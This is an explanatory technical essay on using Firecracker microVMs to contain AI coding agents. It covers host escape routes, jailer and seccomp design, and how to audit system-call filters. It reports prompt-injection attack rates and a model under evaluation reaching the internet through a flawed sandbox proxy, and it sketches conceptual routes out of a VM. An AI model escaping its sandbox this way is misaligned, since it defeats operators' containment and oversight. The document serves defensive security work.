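# MicroVM sandboxes for AI agents: what seccomp audits and escape fuzzing show about containment

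## What a microVM has to keep in, and the ways out

A microVM is a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory and operating system kernel (the core program that manages memory, files and devices) and only a handful of simulated devices. It boots in a fraction of a second and exposes very little of the real machine it runs on. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Firecracker, the best-known program for running microVMs, in December 2018. AWS built it to keep customers' code apart on servers that run thousands of small jobs at once. MicroVMs are now also used to contain AI agents, which are language models that write and run commands to finish a task. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that hosted services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox run agents' code in microVMs. This is less common on developers' own machines. In an informal survey of 80 people by Prasakis, fewer than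 40% of those who used coding agents ran them in any kind of sandbox.

The host is the physical machine and its operating system. The guest is everything inside one virtual machine, including its kernel. Code in the guest has escaped when it can read, change or run things on the host beyond what the operator allowed.

### Why operators treat the guest as hostile

Coding agents usually ask before they run a command, and people usually agree. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired by Anthropic also ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about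 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts. The testers had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. A sandbox is meant to contain commands like the 11% that the reviewer let through.

An agent also reads text that strangers wrote, such as web pages and files. Prompt injection means planting instructions in such text so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, ran 72 such attacks ten times each. With no check on the agent's actions, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automatic reviewer reduced that to 5.83%. Against Anthropic's newest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer and none with one. However, the attackers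 had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks tuned against the newer ones could succeed more often.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a memory flaw in a program that cloud operators use to run virtual machines. The flaw let a malicious guest write into the memory of a process on the host. This made it easy to crash the host, but the model did not manage to build a working exploit. An agent with this ability could find such a flaw without help from an outside attacker.

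Prasakis concludes that the designer should assume an adversary with every privilege inside the sandbox, whatever made the agent hostile. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) also assumes arbitrary commands running in the guest as root, the all-powerful administrator account. Most sessions are far less hostile than this, but the assumption lets designers decide how strong the containment should be without first settling whether a given model is malicious, tricked or merely wrong.

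### The containment claim

Operators want to be able to say that code with full control of a guest, including its kernel, cannot gain privileges on the host.

"Full control" means the attacker can replace the guest's kernel, write new drivers for its devices and send those devices any value. The attacker already has everything the guest holds. "Privileges on the host" covers reading or changing the host's memory or files and running code there. It also covers access to other guests, since they run on the same host. The claim does not cover what the guest does with its own data, or over a network connection that the operator switched on.

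A container, the lighter alternative, supports this claim much less well. It is a group of ordinary processes on the host, and Linux restricts which files, processes and network addresses they can access and how much memory and processor time they can use. But the program inside still makes its system calls, the requests by which a program gets a kernel to read a file or send data, directly to the host's kernel. Linux has more than 350 of these calls, and the standard container setup blocks 44, according to MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025). A single flaw in the code behind the others is enough for an escape, which is why *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends something stronger for agents that run generated code. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reported in October that the security company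 Depthfirst had counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, though any one container can reach only part of the kernel.

An operator can block more system calls, but this breaks programs that need them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a measurement that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls to run without problems. Firecracker instead gives each workload its own kernel and treats that kernel as untrusted. A program inside the microVM makes its system calls to this guest kernel, which can offer the full Linux feature set because a flaw in it endangers only the guest.

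The processor separates the guest from the host. It translates every memory address the guest uses in two steps, first through tables the guest controls and then through tables only the host can change. The second set leads only to the guest's own memory, so nothing the guest writes in the first set can give it access to other memory.

Two pieces of host software interact with the guest as it runs. KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, uses the processor's virtualization features to start, pause and resume the guest. The virtual machine monitor, or VMM, is an ordinary host process that sets up the guest and imitates its devices. Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and the much larger QEMU are all VMMs. Firecracker runs a separate VMM process for each guest.

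Sources disagree about how much safety this provides. The MIT notes, written for a 2025 class, put newly discovered escapes from virtual machines at fewer than one a year, but 2026 alone has produced at least two that ran through the Linux kernel. gVisor is a rival Google design that answers a program's system calls from a separate process on the host. Its *Security Model* warns against inferring safety from the virtualization hardware itself. A virtual machine is about as safe as the host code it exposes, and some of that code is more complicated than a simple system call. The gVisor developers have a competing product to defend, but they are right on this point, as tracing a path out of the guest shows.

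### The path of one packet

Suppose a program in the guest sends a message over the network.

1. The program makes a system call to the guest's kernel. The processor handles the switch inside the guest, and the host takes no part.
2. The guest's kernel wraps the message in a packet. Its network driver follows virtio, a standard for simplified virtual devices in which guest and host exchange data through shared memory, as Red Hat's *deep dive virtio networking and vhost net* explains. The driver puts the packet in that memory and adds an entry to a queue there, with the packet's address and length.
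3. The driver then writes to what it takes for a register on a network card. There is no card. The processor stops running the guest and hands control to KVM, which works out why the guest stopped and sees that the signal reaches the VMM.
4. The VMM reads the queue and collects the packet. Browserbase's *what is firecracker*, a vendor's explainer, describes a single thread in Firecracker that does this for every device the guest has. With a system call of its own, the VMM writes the packet to a TAP device, a virtual network interface in the host's kernel.
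5. The host's kernel treats the packet as traffic arriving on that interface. Typically it acts as router and firewall and rewrites addresses where needed, according to Cloudflare's *Virtual networking 101*, before the packet leaves through the real network card.

From the third step on, host code processes values the guest chose: the register write, the queue entry, and every byte of the packet. The attack surface is the host code that a guest can trigger with data it controls. It excludes the guest's kernel, which the attacker already controls.

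### Five ways out

KVM is the most dangerous place for a flaw because it is part of the host's kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw there bypasses every restriction the operator placed on the VMM process. Agache and colleagues put KVM at 120,000 lines of code in 2020. Januscape, a flaw that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim demonstrated in 2026, had been in its memory-management code since 2010, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. Most installations never run that code, which is used for nested virtualization, an optional feature that lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Turning the feature on therefore adds attack surface.

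A flaw in the VMM is less serious, at least in principle, because it gives the attacker one process on the host, and the operator can take away most of that process's powers beforehand. Firecracker is also designed to make such flaws rare. It had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, against QEMU's 1.4 million, and it is written in Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. The exceptions include code that deals with hardware, which has to handle raw memory addresses. Rust allows this in sections that the programmer marks "unsafe". The flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was in an operation of this type, in a memory-safe VMM.

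The third route runs through host kernel code outside KVM that does work for the guest, such as the networking code that handles its packets. PwnEscape, which the researcher Paulos Yibelo found in 2026, was a flaw in the host's handling of IPv4 packets, not in Firecracker or KVM. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, Yibelo's team, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, turned it into an escape to root on the host, but they ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer, the companion program meant to confine it. Designers can reduce how much of this code a guest reaches by choosing what its devices do. Firecracker gives a guest a virtual disk, which deals only in numbered blocks, rather than a shared host directory, because sharing a directory would expose the host's file system code, which is large and complex, to the guest.

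The fourth way out is through shared hardware. Guests take turns on the same processor cores, and sometimes run on one core simultaneously. Processors save time by guessing what work comes next, and a wrong guess leaves traces in small internal memories that another guest can measure. This can happen even if KVM and the VMM have no bugs. The attacker can read secrets but cannot run anything on the host, though a stolen key may be just as useful. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tried known attacks of this kind and found that Firecracker itself adds nothing to the defences of the processor and the host and guest kernels. AWS agreed, but said that additional measures protected its own services.

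The fifth way out is access the operator grants, so it requires no flaw in the virtual machine. To do useful work, an agent gets a network connection, a copy of a project, and perhaps a key to a paid service. *Coding Agents in KVM* treats all of these as exposed. Even when the user signs in on a separate, trusted device, the guest ends up holding an access token, which an attacker with root in the guest can take and use. Permitted destinations are also a risk. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that one of its models, under evaluation in a sandbox, had reached the open internet through a flaw in a package proxy, the one service its operators had let it contact.

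Prasakis separates this way out from the other four by distinguishing the sandbox's south boundary, which faces the host, from its north boundary, which faces the internet and every other machine. The containment claim covers the south boundary. If a guest copies a project to a stranger's server, it has crossed the north boundary. The containment claim is still true, but that doesn't help the user. An attacker can also reach the host from the north side through a flawed host service that listens on the network. Protection at the north boundary has to sit outside the guest, since whoever controls the guest can switch off anything inside it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox system built on Firecracker, follows this rule by having the host choose each channel the guest receives and checking requests there.

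### Two kinds of evidence

A seccomp filter is a small program that the Linux kernel runs whenever a thread makes a system call, before acting on it. The filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture and the arguments, and returns a verdict, such as allowing the call, refusing it with an error or killing the process. Child processes inherit the filter. In a microVM, the filter applies to the VMM on the host. The guest's kernel handles system calls from the agent's own programs, so the filter never runs for them. It protects the host when an attacker has taken over the VMM and tries to go further. The filter that Agache and colleagues describe allowed only 24 system calls, because a VMM has no use for most of the interface, and 30 variants of ioctl, a catch-all call for sending commands to devices. KVM's interface needed 22 of those 30.

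An audit of such a filter, which means reading the rules and working out what a captured VMM could still do, gives reliable knowledge about part of one escape route, but it doesn't prove containment. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Every permitted call runs kernel code that may have flaws. When an argument is the address of some data, the filter sees only the address. So when the VMM writes a packet to the TAP device, the filter can check that the call is a write and which open file it goes to, but the packet's contents reach the networking code unchecked. Blocking this call would leave the VMM without a network. The filter also doesn't cover KVM's handling of a guest that has just stopped, because that happens inside the kernel.

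A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes or violations of checks the tester has added. For a video decoder, the inputs are corrupted video files. For a VMM, they are things a hostile guest could send, such as queue entries with absurd lengths. A crash is strong evidence of a bug, which is why the gVisor developers, for example, fuzz their replacement kernel continuously.

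A fuzzing run that finds nothing is weaker evidence. FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for much of the internet, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, yet Carlini and colleagues report that fuzzers and human reviewers missed a flaw in it for sixteen years before their model found it. The flaw took effect only when a single frame had thousands of times more subdivisions than ordinary video uses, which randomly altered files almost never produce. A fuzzer also needs a way to detect errors. Writing outside the permitted memory usually triggers a check, but a flaw that leaks a few bytes of the host's data to the guest may not, unless the tester has built a check for it.

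The containment claim covers everything a guest could ever do, but an audit covers only one version of one filter, and a fuzzing campaign covers only the inputs it tried on the configuration it ran. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) argues that a claim about a system in use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. That rule was written for tests of AI systems, but it fits here too. An operator with a tight filter and a year of fuzzing the VMM's network device without finding a bug has good grounds for trusting the VMM. But if that operator has switched on nested virtualization and nobody has closely examined KVM's nested code, the case for the host's safety is only as strong as the evidence for that code.

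## Firecracker's argument for containment

AWS designed Firecracker for two of its services, Lambda and Fargate. Agache and colleagues, the engineers behind it, wanted customers' jobs to be safe from one another, to start quickly and to waste little memory. They could set numerical targets for speed and memory, but isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative", so their case for it is an argument from design. They do not number its premises, but there are five:

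1. The processor keeps the guest's memory apart from the host's.
2. The guest has very few devices through which it can reach host code.
3. The VMM that emulates those devices is a Rust program, and Rust rules out most memory errors.
4. Every microVM has a VMM process of its own.
5. The jailer and a seccomp filter leave that process with very little power over the host.

Memory separation, a small number of devices and the use of Rust are meant to stop a guest from taking over host code. The separate process and the jail limit the damage if a guest takes over the VMM anyway. None of the five measures addresses access that the operator grants. The developers rely mostly on host settings to guard against leaks through the shared processor.

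### Memory separation depends on KVM

The processor uses address translation to confine the guest to its own memory. It also manages the guest's access to registers, the small stores inside the processor that control how it runs. Each time the guest stops, the processor saves the guest's privileged registers and reloads the host's, so the guest cannot leave behind a setting that affects the host. According to the MIT notes, the guest cannot escape "if the host configures things properly".

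Firecracker's argument for containment assumes that the processor works as specified and that KVM fills in the memory translation tables correctly. If even one entry still pointed to a page of memory after KVM had given that page to something else, the guest could read or change host memory without exploiting any flaw in Firecracker.

The Linux community maintains KVM, and Weissman and colleagues do not count it as part of Firecracker. Agache and colleagues knew of much smaller alternatives, such as the research systems Muen and Nova, but found none mature and portable enough for AWS. Linux also let AWS's staff manage microVMs with familiar tools, since each one appears on the host as an ordinary process that they can list or kill. In return, the engineers accepted a larger trusted computing base, which is the code that must be correct for the system to be secure. Memory separation blocks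 the most direct escape route only while KVM has no flaw that a guest can exploit.

### Few devices, written in Rust

QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices, while in 2020 Firecracker offered only a network card, a disk, serial ports (simple text connections) and part of an old keyboard controller. The keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines of Rust, the serial port about 250 and the disk about 1,400. Agache and colleagues built Firecracker from crosvm, the VMM in Google's Chrome OS, mainly by deleting code. They removed USB, graphics and a protocol for sharing host directories.

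The device set has since grown to include one that supplies the guest with random numbers, and the release notes for Firecracker 1.16.0 list a fix for it. A guest could request so much randomness at once that Firecracker used more of the host's memory than the guest had provided, so the developers capped each request at 64 KiB. The flaw could exhaust a host's memory but did not let a guest escape. Rust does not prevent it, because requesting too much memory breaks none of the language's rules.

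Firecracker's protection against memory errors depends on the compiler and on the programmers' care in the sections they mark "unsafe". A single memory error that a guest can trigger would disprove any claim that Firecracker has none, and Weissman and colleagues point to a security flaw from 2019, CVE-2019-18960. The argument for containment can therefore reasonably assume only that such errors are rare.

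Rust and the small device set both address flaws in the VMM, and the choice of devices also limits how much other host kernel code a guest can reach. The number of devices is a poor measure of how much code that is, though. The network card is a small piece of Rust, but it relies on the host's entire networking system.

### One process, three kinds of thread

Each Firecracker process runs one microVM and has three kinds of thread, according to Last Week in AWS's *Firecracker internals*. The API thread runs a small web server that the operator's software uses to configure and start the microVM. The server listens on a Unix socket, a local channel that appears as a file on the host. The VMM thread emulates the guest's devices. Each of the guest's processor cores has its own vCPU thread, which repeatedly calls KVM to run the guest.

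A vCPU thread alternates between running the guest's instructions and running Firecracker's own code. While it runs the guest's instructions, the host schedules it like any other thread, but the processor restricts what those instructions can do. When the guest does something that KVM cannot handle alone, KVM returns control to Firecracker, and the same thread runs Firecracker's code on values that the guest chose. The processor then no longer confines the thread, so containment depends only on that code being correct.

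Firecracker's design treats vCPU threads as running malicious code from the moment they start. The host has no reliable way to notice when a guest turns hostile, so a defence that waited for signs of an attack could start too late. An agent might compile a project for an hour and then install a poisoned package, and the host would see the same kinds of request before and after. AWS's launch post called customers' workloads both "sacred" and "malicious", so the operator must neither interfere with them nor trust them. Firecracker's design also distrusts the guest's kernel. Weissman and colleagues tested a slightly weaker attacker, one who doesn't control that kernel, because Lambda's customers don't control it either. An agent with root in its guest is closer to an attacker who does.

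According to Firecracker's seccomp document, each vCPU thread loads its filter right before it runs guest code, the VMM thread loads its own before any guest code runs, and the API thread loads its own before it starts its web server. Each type of thread has a different filter, but the filters cannot protect the threads from each other because the threads share memory. An attacker who controls one thread can alter data that another is about to use, and might get it to make a system call that the first thread's filter forbids. The cautious assumption is that an attacker who has taken over the process can make any system call that at least one thread's filter allows.

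Each microVM runs in its own process, so an attacker who takes over a VMM gains access only to their own guest. This relies on the host kernel to keep processes apart, and it fails wherever two microVMs share something. According to Firecracker's jailer document, the jailer makes a new copy of the Firecracker program for every microVM so that no two processes share the program's memory. Other shared parts are harder to remove. On each Lambda server, a single process called the MicroManager exchanges messages with every microVM, and Agache and colleagues describe its protocol as important for security for that reason. An agent platform that collects results from all its sandboxes through one host service has the same weakness, and a flaw in that service could expose every customer's guest.

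### Building the jail

The jailer starts with root privileges, which it needs to build the jail. It closes the files it inherited, makes a directory for the microVM and copies the Firecracker program into it. It sets resource limits, by default a maximum of 2,048 open files. Then it uses chroot to make that directory the root of the file system for the process, so that no path leads to the host's other files. Inside the jail it creates two device files, one for KVM and one for TAP devices. Finally it switches to an unprivileged user and group that the operator has chosen, and runs Firecracker.

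Agache and colleagues also describe the jail as isolating the process with namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of system resource, such as the network interfaces or the list of running processes. The jailer always creates a file system namespace, but it joins a separate network namespace only if the operator names one, and it creates a separate process namespace only on request. It also applies the values that the operator supplies for control groups, or cgroups, which cap a process's memory and processor time. Weissman and colleagues note that Firecracker comes with no such values. The jail may therefore differ considerably from one operator to another.

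Agache and colleagues wrote that the jailer sets the seccomp filter, but the Firecracker process now loads its filters itself. Without the jailer, the process still loads them but keeps whatever privileges it started with, which were root's in the PwnEscape demonstration. Debug builds of Firecracker get no default filters, even when run with the jailer.

### What an attacker gains from a captured VMM

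If a guest exploits a flaw in the emulated network card and takes over the VMM process, the attacker can run code on the host. Strictly speaking, containment has then failed, but the jail determines how much the attacker can do from there.

An attacker who captures the Firecracker process already controlled the guest's memory and disk. The attacker now also gains the other files in the jail, including the API socket, and the process's open connections to the host kernel. The attacker can write packets straight to the TAP device, bypassing Firecracker's own limits on network traffic, because the code that enforces them runs inside the captured process. The attacker can also send KVM the commands that Firecracker uses to manage the virtual machine, which the seccomp filter has to permit. These commands expose parts of KVM that the guest could not reach, since a guest affects KVM only through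 what it does while it runs. The jail has to include KVM's device file because Firecracker cannot run a guest without it.

The attacker still can't access the host's other files, control other users' processes or use any power that Linux reserves for root. Becoming root on the host requires either a mistake by the operator or a flaw in the host kernel.

A typical mistake would be to run a privileged program on the host that reads a file from the jail and trusts its contents. Another is to run several microVMs as the same user, because a process that breaks out of its jail could then open the other microVMs' files. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* therefore advise a unique user and group for each instance.

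A kernel flaw is more serious. If the attacker can trigger one with calls the filter permits, such as a KVM command or a packet write, the attack runs with the kernel's own privileges. The chroot, the namespaces and the unprivileged user restrict what the kernel will do for a process, but not the kernel itself.

### Why the layers do not multiply

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the layers in such a design gives a reliable estimate of its strength only if the layers fail independently. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of capturing the VMM, and the unprivileged user, the chroot, the namespaces and the seccomp filter would each fail 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of escape.

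That calculation is sound only if the layers fail independently. Here the same host kernel enforces all four layers around the VMM. Kernel memory holds the records of the process's user, root directory, namespaces and filter, so an attacker who can write to that memory can change or ignore all of them.

Let V be the event that the attacker captures the VMM. Let K be the event that the attacker can then exploit a kernel flaw through the permitted calls, and let G be the event that the guest can exploit a kernel flaw directly, without the VMM. Either route leads to root, so

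P(root on the host) ≥ max( P(G), P(V) × P(K given V) ).

If K has a 1 in 20 chance once the VMM is compromised, the route through the VMM alone has a chance of 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the first estimate. If G has a 1 in 100 chance, the total is at least 1 in 100, and adding layers around the VMM can't bring it below that. G includes flaws in KVM's handling of a running guest and in the host's processing of a guest's packets.

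The attacker's skill also links the layers. An attacker who has found and exploited a flaw in a small Rust program is probably better than average at finding one in the kernel, so P(K given V) should be higher than the probability of K for an attacker chosen at random.

The layers are still worth having. The seccomp filter reduces the kernel code a compromised VMM can run, which lowers the chance that it can reach an exploitable flaw. Running as an unprivileged user has some of the same effect, because the kernel rejects many of that user's requests early. A chroot mostly protects files from a process while the host kernel is intact. An operator with limited time would usually gain more by removing kernel code from the guest's reach than by adding another restriction enforced by the same kernel.

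Flaws in the VMM and the kernel are more plausibly independent than flaws in two different VMMs. Different people wrote Firecracker and KVM, in different languages, and a mistake in Firecracker's disk code does not suggest a mistake in KVM. Cloud Hypervisor, however, shares much of its code with Firecracker, and the rust-vmm project maintains shared components for VMMs of this family. An operator who ran both VMMs to spread the risk could find the same flaw in each.

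### How much of the host kernel a microVM uses

If the shared kernel is the main weakness, the amount of kernel code a sandbox uses matters more than the size of its VMM. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) measured this by running small benchmark programs directly on Linux, in Linux containers, in gVisor and in Firecracker, and recording which lines of the host's kernel, including KVM, each setup executed. They assumed that a system relying on more lines of kernel code is less secure (Farrow, 2020).

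Firecracker and gVisor both caused the host to execute substantially more kernel code than the same programs did when they ran directly on Linux. gVisor and ordinary containers used largely the same kernel code, though with different frequency. These results are surprising because Firecracker and gVisor are designed to move work out of the host's kernel, and both permit far fewer system calls than containers do. The MIT notes, which draw on the same study, list 36 permitted calls for Firecracker, between 53 and 68 for gVisor, and more than 300 for containers.

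The two measures differ because some system calls give access to far more kernel code than others. One call, ioctl, gives access to KVM, which had more than twice as much code as Firecracker in 2020. A program running directly on Linux never uses KVM, so all the KVM code that a microVM needs is an addition. Firecracker's developers also deliberately left as much as they could to Linux. The host kernel divides processor time among microVMs, manages their memory, carries their packets and stores their disk blocks. Agache and colleagues argue that such components take decades to get right and that Linux's versions have proved themselves at scale. Relying on Linux made the VMM small but left this work in the host kernel.

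gVisor gets to a similar result differently. The process that answers a program's system calls makes calls of its own to the host, and a helper process opens files on its behalf.

More lines of code may not mean more danger. Agache and colleagues cite research by Li and others that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and say that in their experience a VMM mostly uses such code. On this view, a large amount of heavily used code can be safer than a small amount of rarely used code. They also cite a study by Williams and others in which virtualization called fewer host kernel functions than running programs directly. This seems to conflict with the line counts of Anjali and colleagues, but the two studies measured different systems in different units, so both can be right.

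The argument has some force for ordinary guests, but a hostile guest will look for paths outside the popular ones. Benchmarks exercise the code that well-behaved programs use, so the figures from Anjali and colleagues are a lower bound on what an attacker could reach. The figures also count every line equally, whether or not it handles data that the guest controls. The study shows that a small VMM does not guarantee a small amount of exposed host code. It does not show that Firecracker is less safe than a container, which leaves even rarely used parts of the kernel open to direct calls.

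### What the operator has to supply

According to Firecracker's README, the security of microVMs depends on "a well configured Linux host operating system". The project's production recommendations show how much work that configuration takes.

Keeping the host kernel up to date comes first because Firecracker cannot fix bugs in KVM. In one example from the recommendations, KVM mishandled the guest's cached address translations, and a process in the guest could read another process's memory. The leak was entirely inside the guest, but fixing it required a patch to the host kernel. On Lambda, AWS replaces each server's whole system image instead of patching running servers, then checks that the new version has reached every machine. Operators with a few servers seldom have a comparable process, and a laptop that runs agents gets its kernel updates when its owner restarts it.

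A second group of settings concerns the processor and memory. The recommendations ask operators to:

- turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets two threads run on one core at once;
- stop the kernel from merging identical pages of memory that belong to different processes;
- avoid writing guests' memory out to disk;
- check that the kernel's defences against known processor flaws are on;
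- use memory chips that resist Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored data by reading neighbouring cells very rapidly.

AWS enables these protections for Lambda and Fargate, but Agache and colleagues accept that users in less demanding settings may skip some of them for speed. The list can also have gaps. In 2023 Weissman and colleagues found that it omitted a kernel setting needed to defend against several attacks, although most Linux distributions enable that setting by default. The advice on SMT also disappeared from the document at one point, until Manwaring restored it in *Add back guidance to disable SMT*. The revised text assumes that tenants run arbitrary code and that each Firecracker process serves a single tenant. The second assumption fails if an operator puts two customers' agents into one microVM.

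Even without a sophisticated attack, a guest can write endlessly to its serial port. Firecracker passes the output to the host without a limit, so the operator has to cap the storage it uses. Disabling the port when the guest boots is not enough, because the guest can turn it back on. Firecracker's log files also need a cap, since a guest's actions can generate entries.

Snapshots give operators duties that the 2020 argument did not need to cover. A snapshot is a saved copy of a running microVM, including its memory, that can be used to start new ones almost immediately. Early versions of Firecracker could not make them, as LWN reported. They are attractive for agent platforms because one prepared environment, with its tools already loaded, can serve thousands of sessions. But the snapshot file contains any password or key that was in the guest's memory, and every microVM started from it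 receives a copy. The new microVMs also begin with the same internal state for generating random numbers, so two of them may produce the same secret key unless something refreshes that state. Anyone who can alter the file also controls data that the VMM loads before the guest runs any instructions. The operator therefore has to protect snapshot files as carefully as the host's own programs.

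## Auditing the system-call filters of five agent sandboxes

Firecracker's containment relies partly on a seccomp filter that limits what a compromised VMM can do to the host. An outsider can check the filter directly, because it is a short program with a fixed list of permitted system calls, and an administrator can copy it out of a running process. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) checked five products that run agents' code. Two had no filter, and a third seemed to have none until they checked all of its threads.

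### What a filter receives and returns

Debian's manual page lists the contents of the record that a filter receives: the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six 64-bit arguments. The filter can load a field, compare it with a constant and jump to another instruction depending on the result. It ends by returning an action, such as allowing the call, refusing it, killing the process, killing only the thread, or handing the decision to a supervising process.

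*Seccomp* (Kerrisk, 2023) traces the filter language to 1992, when programmers created it for tcpdump, a tool that captures selected network packets. A filter keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can't allow a call during start-up and refuse it afterwards. Firecracker gets much the same effect by loading its filters late. A process can add filters but never remove them, so an attacker who takes control of a VMM can't turn off its filter without first compromising the kernel.

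The architecture code matters because one number can stand for different calls. A 64-bit Intel or AMD machine usually also accepts calls from 32-bit programs, which have their own numbering. Number 16 is ioctl in the 64-bit list but changes a file's owner in the 32-bit list. A filter that checked only the number would confuse the two. *Seccomp*, a checklist for reviewing filters by the security firm Trail of Bits, starts with the architecture check and adds one for x32, a rarely used third set of calls whose numbers begin at 0x40000000.

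The filter language has no instruction for following an address to the data stored there. The Linux kernel documentation presents this as a safeguard. If a filter could read the name of a file that a program wants to open, another thread could change the name after the filter approved it and before the kernel used it. The same limit prevents a filter from restricting a call by file name or network destination. Some calls, such as clone3, which starts new threads and processes, pass nearly all their options in memory that the filter can't read. Trail of Bits recommends refusing clone3 with the error code for a call that the kernel lacks, because programs then fall back to the older clone, which passes its options as plain arguments.

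A filter applies to the thread that installs it and to whatever that thread starts later. Threads that are already running are unaffected unless the programmer uses an option, described in Ubuntu's manual page, that gives every thread in the process the same filters. One process can therefore have both filtered and unfiltered threads, a fault that an early version of Firecracker had. Firecracker's release notes list a fix that applied the filters to all threads, in the same release that turned filtering on by default.

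### One rule, step by step

KVM has no system calls of its own. A VMM controls it through ioctl, which takes a number standing for an open file, a request code, and a third argument whose meaning depends on the request. Allowing ioctl outright would let a captured VMM send any command to any device it has open, so the filter has to look at the request code. A simplified rule works like this:

1. Load the architecture code. If it isn't the 64-bit one, kill the process.
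2. Load the call number. If it isn't 16, go to the rules for other calls.
3. Load the second argument, which is the request code.
4. Compare it with each code on a list, such as KVM_RUN, which starts or resumes the guest. If one matches, allow the call.
5. If none matches, return the default action, which refuses the call.

When a vCPU thread asks KVM to resume its guest, the request passes at the fourth step. If an attacker has taken control of the thread and uses it to send a terminal the command for inserting typed characters, the command matches no entry and the kernel refuses it.

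The rule doesn't check which open file the request goes to. Different drivers can give the same code different meanings, so the jail has to limit which devices the process can open. The rule also can't inspect the data that the third argument points to when that argument is an address. For example, to give a guest its memory, the VMM passes KVM the address of a structure that describes which part of the VMM's memory to use. The filter can approve this request without seeing the structure's contents, which only KVM can check.

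A filter can also compare the wrong number of bits. System-call arguments have 64 bits, but filter instructions handle 32 at a time, so a programmer has to decide whether to check one half or both. The kernel uses only the lower half of an ioctl request code. If a filter lists permitted requests and compares all 64 bits, a code with stray upper bits matches nothing and the kernel refuses it, which is harmless. If the filter lists forbidden requests instead, the kernel carries out the forbidden request because the code doesn't match the list. Lists of permitted calls are therefore safer, and they also refuse calls that Linux gained after the programmer wrote them.

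### How to audit a filter

An auditor can get the policy from the source code or from a running process. Firecracker keeps its policy in a JSON file for each supported platform. According to Firecracker's guide to the format, the file maps each kind of thread to a filter, and each filter has one action for calls that match a rule and a default action for the rest. The source code shows what the developers intended, but the operator may be running a debug build or a product that changed the settings. Inspecting a live process shows which policy is in force. Linux reports each thread's seccomp mode in its status file, where 0 means no filter and 2 means a filter is installed. Because a filter that allows every call also gives a 2, the auditor still has to read the rules, which a tool called seccomp-tools can extract from the process and list.

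The auditor has to repeat this for every thread. Threads share memory, so the process is only as restricted as its least restricted thread.

The next things to audit are a filter's default action and its checks on arguments. Killing the process stops an attacker at the first forbidden call and leaves a trace in the logs, whereas returning an error lets a compromised process try one call after another. But if the list omits a call the VMM needs, killing the process crashes a customer's microVM, which gives developers a reason to allow more than they need. BoxLite, a sandbox library, is an example. Its developers removed every argument restriction from Firecracker's filters to get them working with libkrun, a different VMM. The source code describes the resulting filter of about 106 entries as intentionally broad and marks it for tightening. Counting the allowed calls would not reveal this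 change, because ioctl counts as one call whether the filter permits thirty requests or all of them.

The auditor then records which calls the program makes in normal work and compares them with the list. Listed calls that the program never made are candidates for removal, though it may need some of them to handle rare events such as a disk error.

Finally, the auditor matches the remaining calls to kinds of kernel flaw that attackers have used before. Several entries on the Trail of Bits checklist are useful here:

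- io_uring, a fast method for reading and writing, lets a program queue operations in shared memory. The kernel carries them out without running the filter on each one, so the checklist asks for all io_uring calls to be blocked.
- Several calls may do the same thing. Four versions of chmod change a file's permissions, and blocking three of them achieves nothing.
- userfaultfd lets a program pause memory accesses at a moment it chooses, which can make an attack that depends on exact timing work every time.

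A call outside these groups may still have an undiscovered flaw. The matching only shows whether the filter blocks the routes that past attackers used.

### Where lists of permitted calls come from

Developers can write the list by hand, as Firecracker's did, or generate it. Two research tools from 2020, sysfilter and Confine, generated lists by static analysis, which means studying the code without running it. Sysfilter took a compiled program and its libraries, identified which functions could call which others, and listed every system call the program might reach. Confine applied the idea to the programs in a container. Static analysis has to include any call it can't rule out, so its lists are longer than necessary. Recording the calls of a running program gives a shorter list but can miss calls that only unusual events trigger. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite later work by Zhan and others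 that combined the two methods on 100 programs from Docker Hub, a public collection of container images.

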